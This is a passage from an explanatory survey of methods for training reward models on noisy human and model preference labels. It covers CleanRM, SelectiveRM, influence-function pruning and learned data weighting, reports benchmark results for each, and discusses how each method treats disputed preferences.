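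The researchers used HelpSteer (labeled by people), UltraFeedback (labeled by a model) and PKU-SafeRLHF (labeled by both). They set aside 5% of the training labels as trusted and reversed some of the others, at rates that varied from answer to answer. The table gives R² on unaltered test labels, which is 1 for a perfect predictor, 0 for one that always gives the average label, and negative for one that does worse than that. Co-teaching is a simple filter in which two networks pick low-loss examples for each other.

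| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Co-teaching | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| Corrected loss, one rate for all | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM beat both ordinary training and the simple filter by a wide margin on HelpSteer and by less on the other two datasets. The third row shows the loss from assuming a uniform rate. The experiment's design favours CleanRM, however, because the researchers created noise that varied by item, which is the kind CleanRM models. The main comparison also has no run trained on the trusted labels alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain those labels could provide by themselves. Several competing methods did better than CleanRM on mean absolute error, another measure of accuracy.

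A later test is closer to practical use, although the label noise was still artificial. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with each reward model and measured its safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The model scored 0.794 with CleanRM, 0.749 with the best competitor and 0.665 with the reward model trained on all the data.

CleanRM treats disputes as errors. In the researchers' example, one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy. They accept that neither quality always matters more, but they assume that the true preference is for practical help, so a vote for empathy counts as noise. A trusted set doesn't remove this problem, because whoever labels it decides which preference counts as true.

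### Leaving out labels that contradict similar ones

Some of the same researchers had already used optimal transport to reject labels instead of correcting them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes SelectiveRM, which matches recorded labels to the reward model's current predictions. A match gets a higher penalty if the answers differ in meaning or if the label and the prediction differ. The developer sets the share of the data to match, such as 80%, and SelectiveRM leaves the 20% with the highest penalties out of that training step.

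If an answer labelled bad closely resembles many answers labelled good, the reward model will probably predict a good label for it. The recorded label then has a high loss, so the filter leaves the answer out of that training step. The answer can return in a later step if the predictions change.

With artificially reversed labels, SelectiveRM improved on training with all the data, raising R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Co-teaching reached 0.119, 0.416 and 0.671 on the same datasets. Most of SelectiveRM's improvement came from leaving out the poorest matches. A version that used only labels and predictions, without meaning, still scored 0.279, 0.450 and 0.751. In the later tests for CleanRM, with a different pattern of noise, SelectiveRM scored between 0.025 and 0.057 below CleanRM, but it needed no trusted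 labels.

The best share to match was roughly one minus the share of wrong labels. Developers don't know the share of wrong labels in real data, but Pan and colleagues estimated it for public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that are unlikely according to a model's predictions. It flagged 4% of HelpSteer, 6% of UltraFeedback, 39% of Anthropic's human preference data and 48% of SHP.

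The last figure can't be an error rate. If 48% of SHP's labels were wrong at random, each label would carry about 0.0014 bits of information, and a random tenth of the dataset would carry about 55 bits. Yet Qi and colleagues' reward model scored 69% on RewardBench after training on such a tenth, so many of the flagged labels must be informative. The method may flag them because it judges each answer on its own, so a good answer that lost to a better one may look mislabelled.

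SelectiveRM explicitly assumes that correct labels are more consistent with the labels on similar answers than wrong labels are. A label that reflects a minority preference fails this test even when the annotator is careful. If most short repair guides are labelled bad, the method will tend to reject a "good" label from someone who wants five steps and no preamble.

### Measuring a pair's effect on a target set

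A developer can avoid asking whether a label is wrong by measuring whether it helps. Influence functions estimate how the loss on chosen test cases would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a training pair i and a validation pair j, the estimate is

influence = −∇L(j)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i).

The two gradients show which way each pair pushes the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss and accounts for its curvature. A positive value means that giving pair i more weight would raise the loss on pair j.

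In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) used influence functions to remove pairs from a public set of human judgments on summaries. Calculating H for a whole language model is impractical, so they considered only the 0.12% of parameters that their training method changed. They ranked about 8,500 pairs by average influence on 100 validation pairs, removed the worst and retrained the reward model.

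Removing the worst 10% raised accuracy by at most 1.5% over training on everything, which wasn't statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. The researchers report that it did beat random pruning and a simpler method based on gradient similarity, which found harmful pairs about as well as random choice. To save computation, the researchers had deleted the posts that the summaries described, so the reward model couldn't check a summary against its source. Some correct labels may therefore have looked harmful only because the reason for them was missing.

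Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use the effect on a target set to weight pairs instead of removing them. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Train the reward model for a while with the current weights.
2. Calculate how a small change in each pair's weight would have changed the loss on the target set, following the effect through all the training steps in that stretch.
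3. Raise the weights of pairs that lower the target loss, and reduce the others, to zero if necessary.

A developer can also learn a rule that sets an answer's weight from its content, then apply that rule to new data. Data weights learned with a small model can be used to train a much larger one. Choosing weights by looking only one training step ahead works considerably worse, which the researchers think may explain why some earlier attempts at data weighting failed.

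One experiment used 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena users to train a half-billion-parameter reward model. The target set held 6,796 preferences about science, mathematics and code. On separate test pairs of the same kind, weighting gave a loss of 0.578, 15% lower than the loss from training on all the data with equal weights. Three other methods scored each pair and kept only the highest-scoring ones, and the best of these gave a loss of 0.619.

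The 15% figure implies that ordinary training had a loss of about 0.68, barely below the 0.69 of a model that gives every answer the same score. This fits the Skywork team's finding that raw Arena votes made poor training data for tests of correctness. Unlike the unweighted model, the selection methods used the 6,796 target preferences, so the gain over them, about 7%, is a fairer measure of what weighting adds.

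Neither method assumes that a disputed comparison contains an error. How they treat it depends on the target set. If 60 of the 100 validation pairs favour short summaries and 40 favour long ones, a vote for a long summary will tend to look harmful, however careful the annotator was. If the target set is about science, the procedure evaluates a vote on how to console a grieving user by its effect on answers about chemistry. Driss and colleagues want to rely less on people's views of good data, but somebody still has to choose the target set. A developer who wants the reward model to learn from disputes would have to include some in that set, with every vote recorded.
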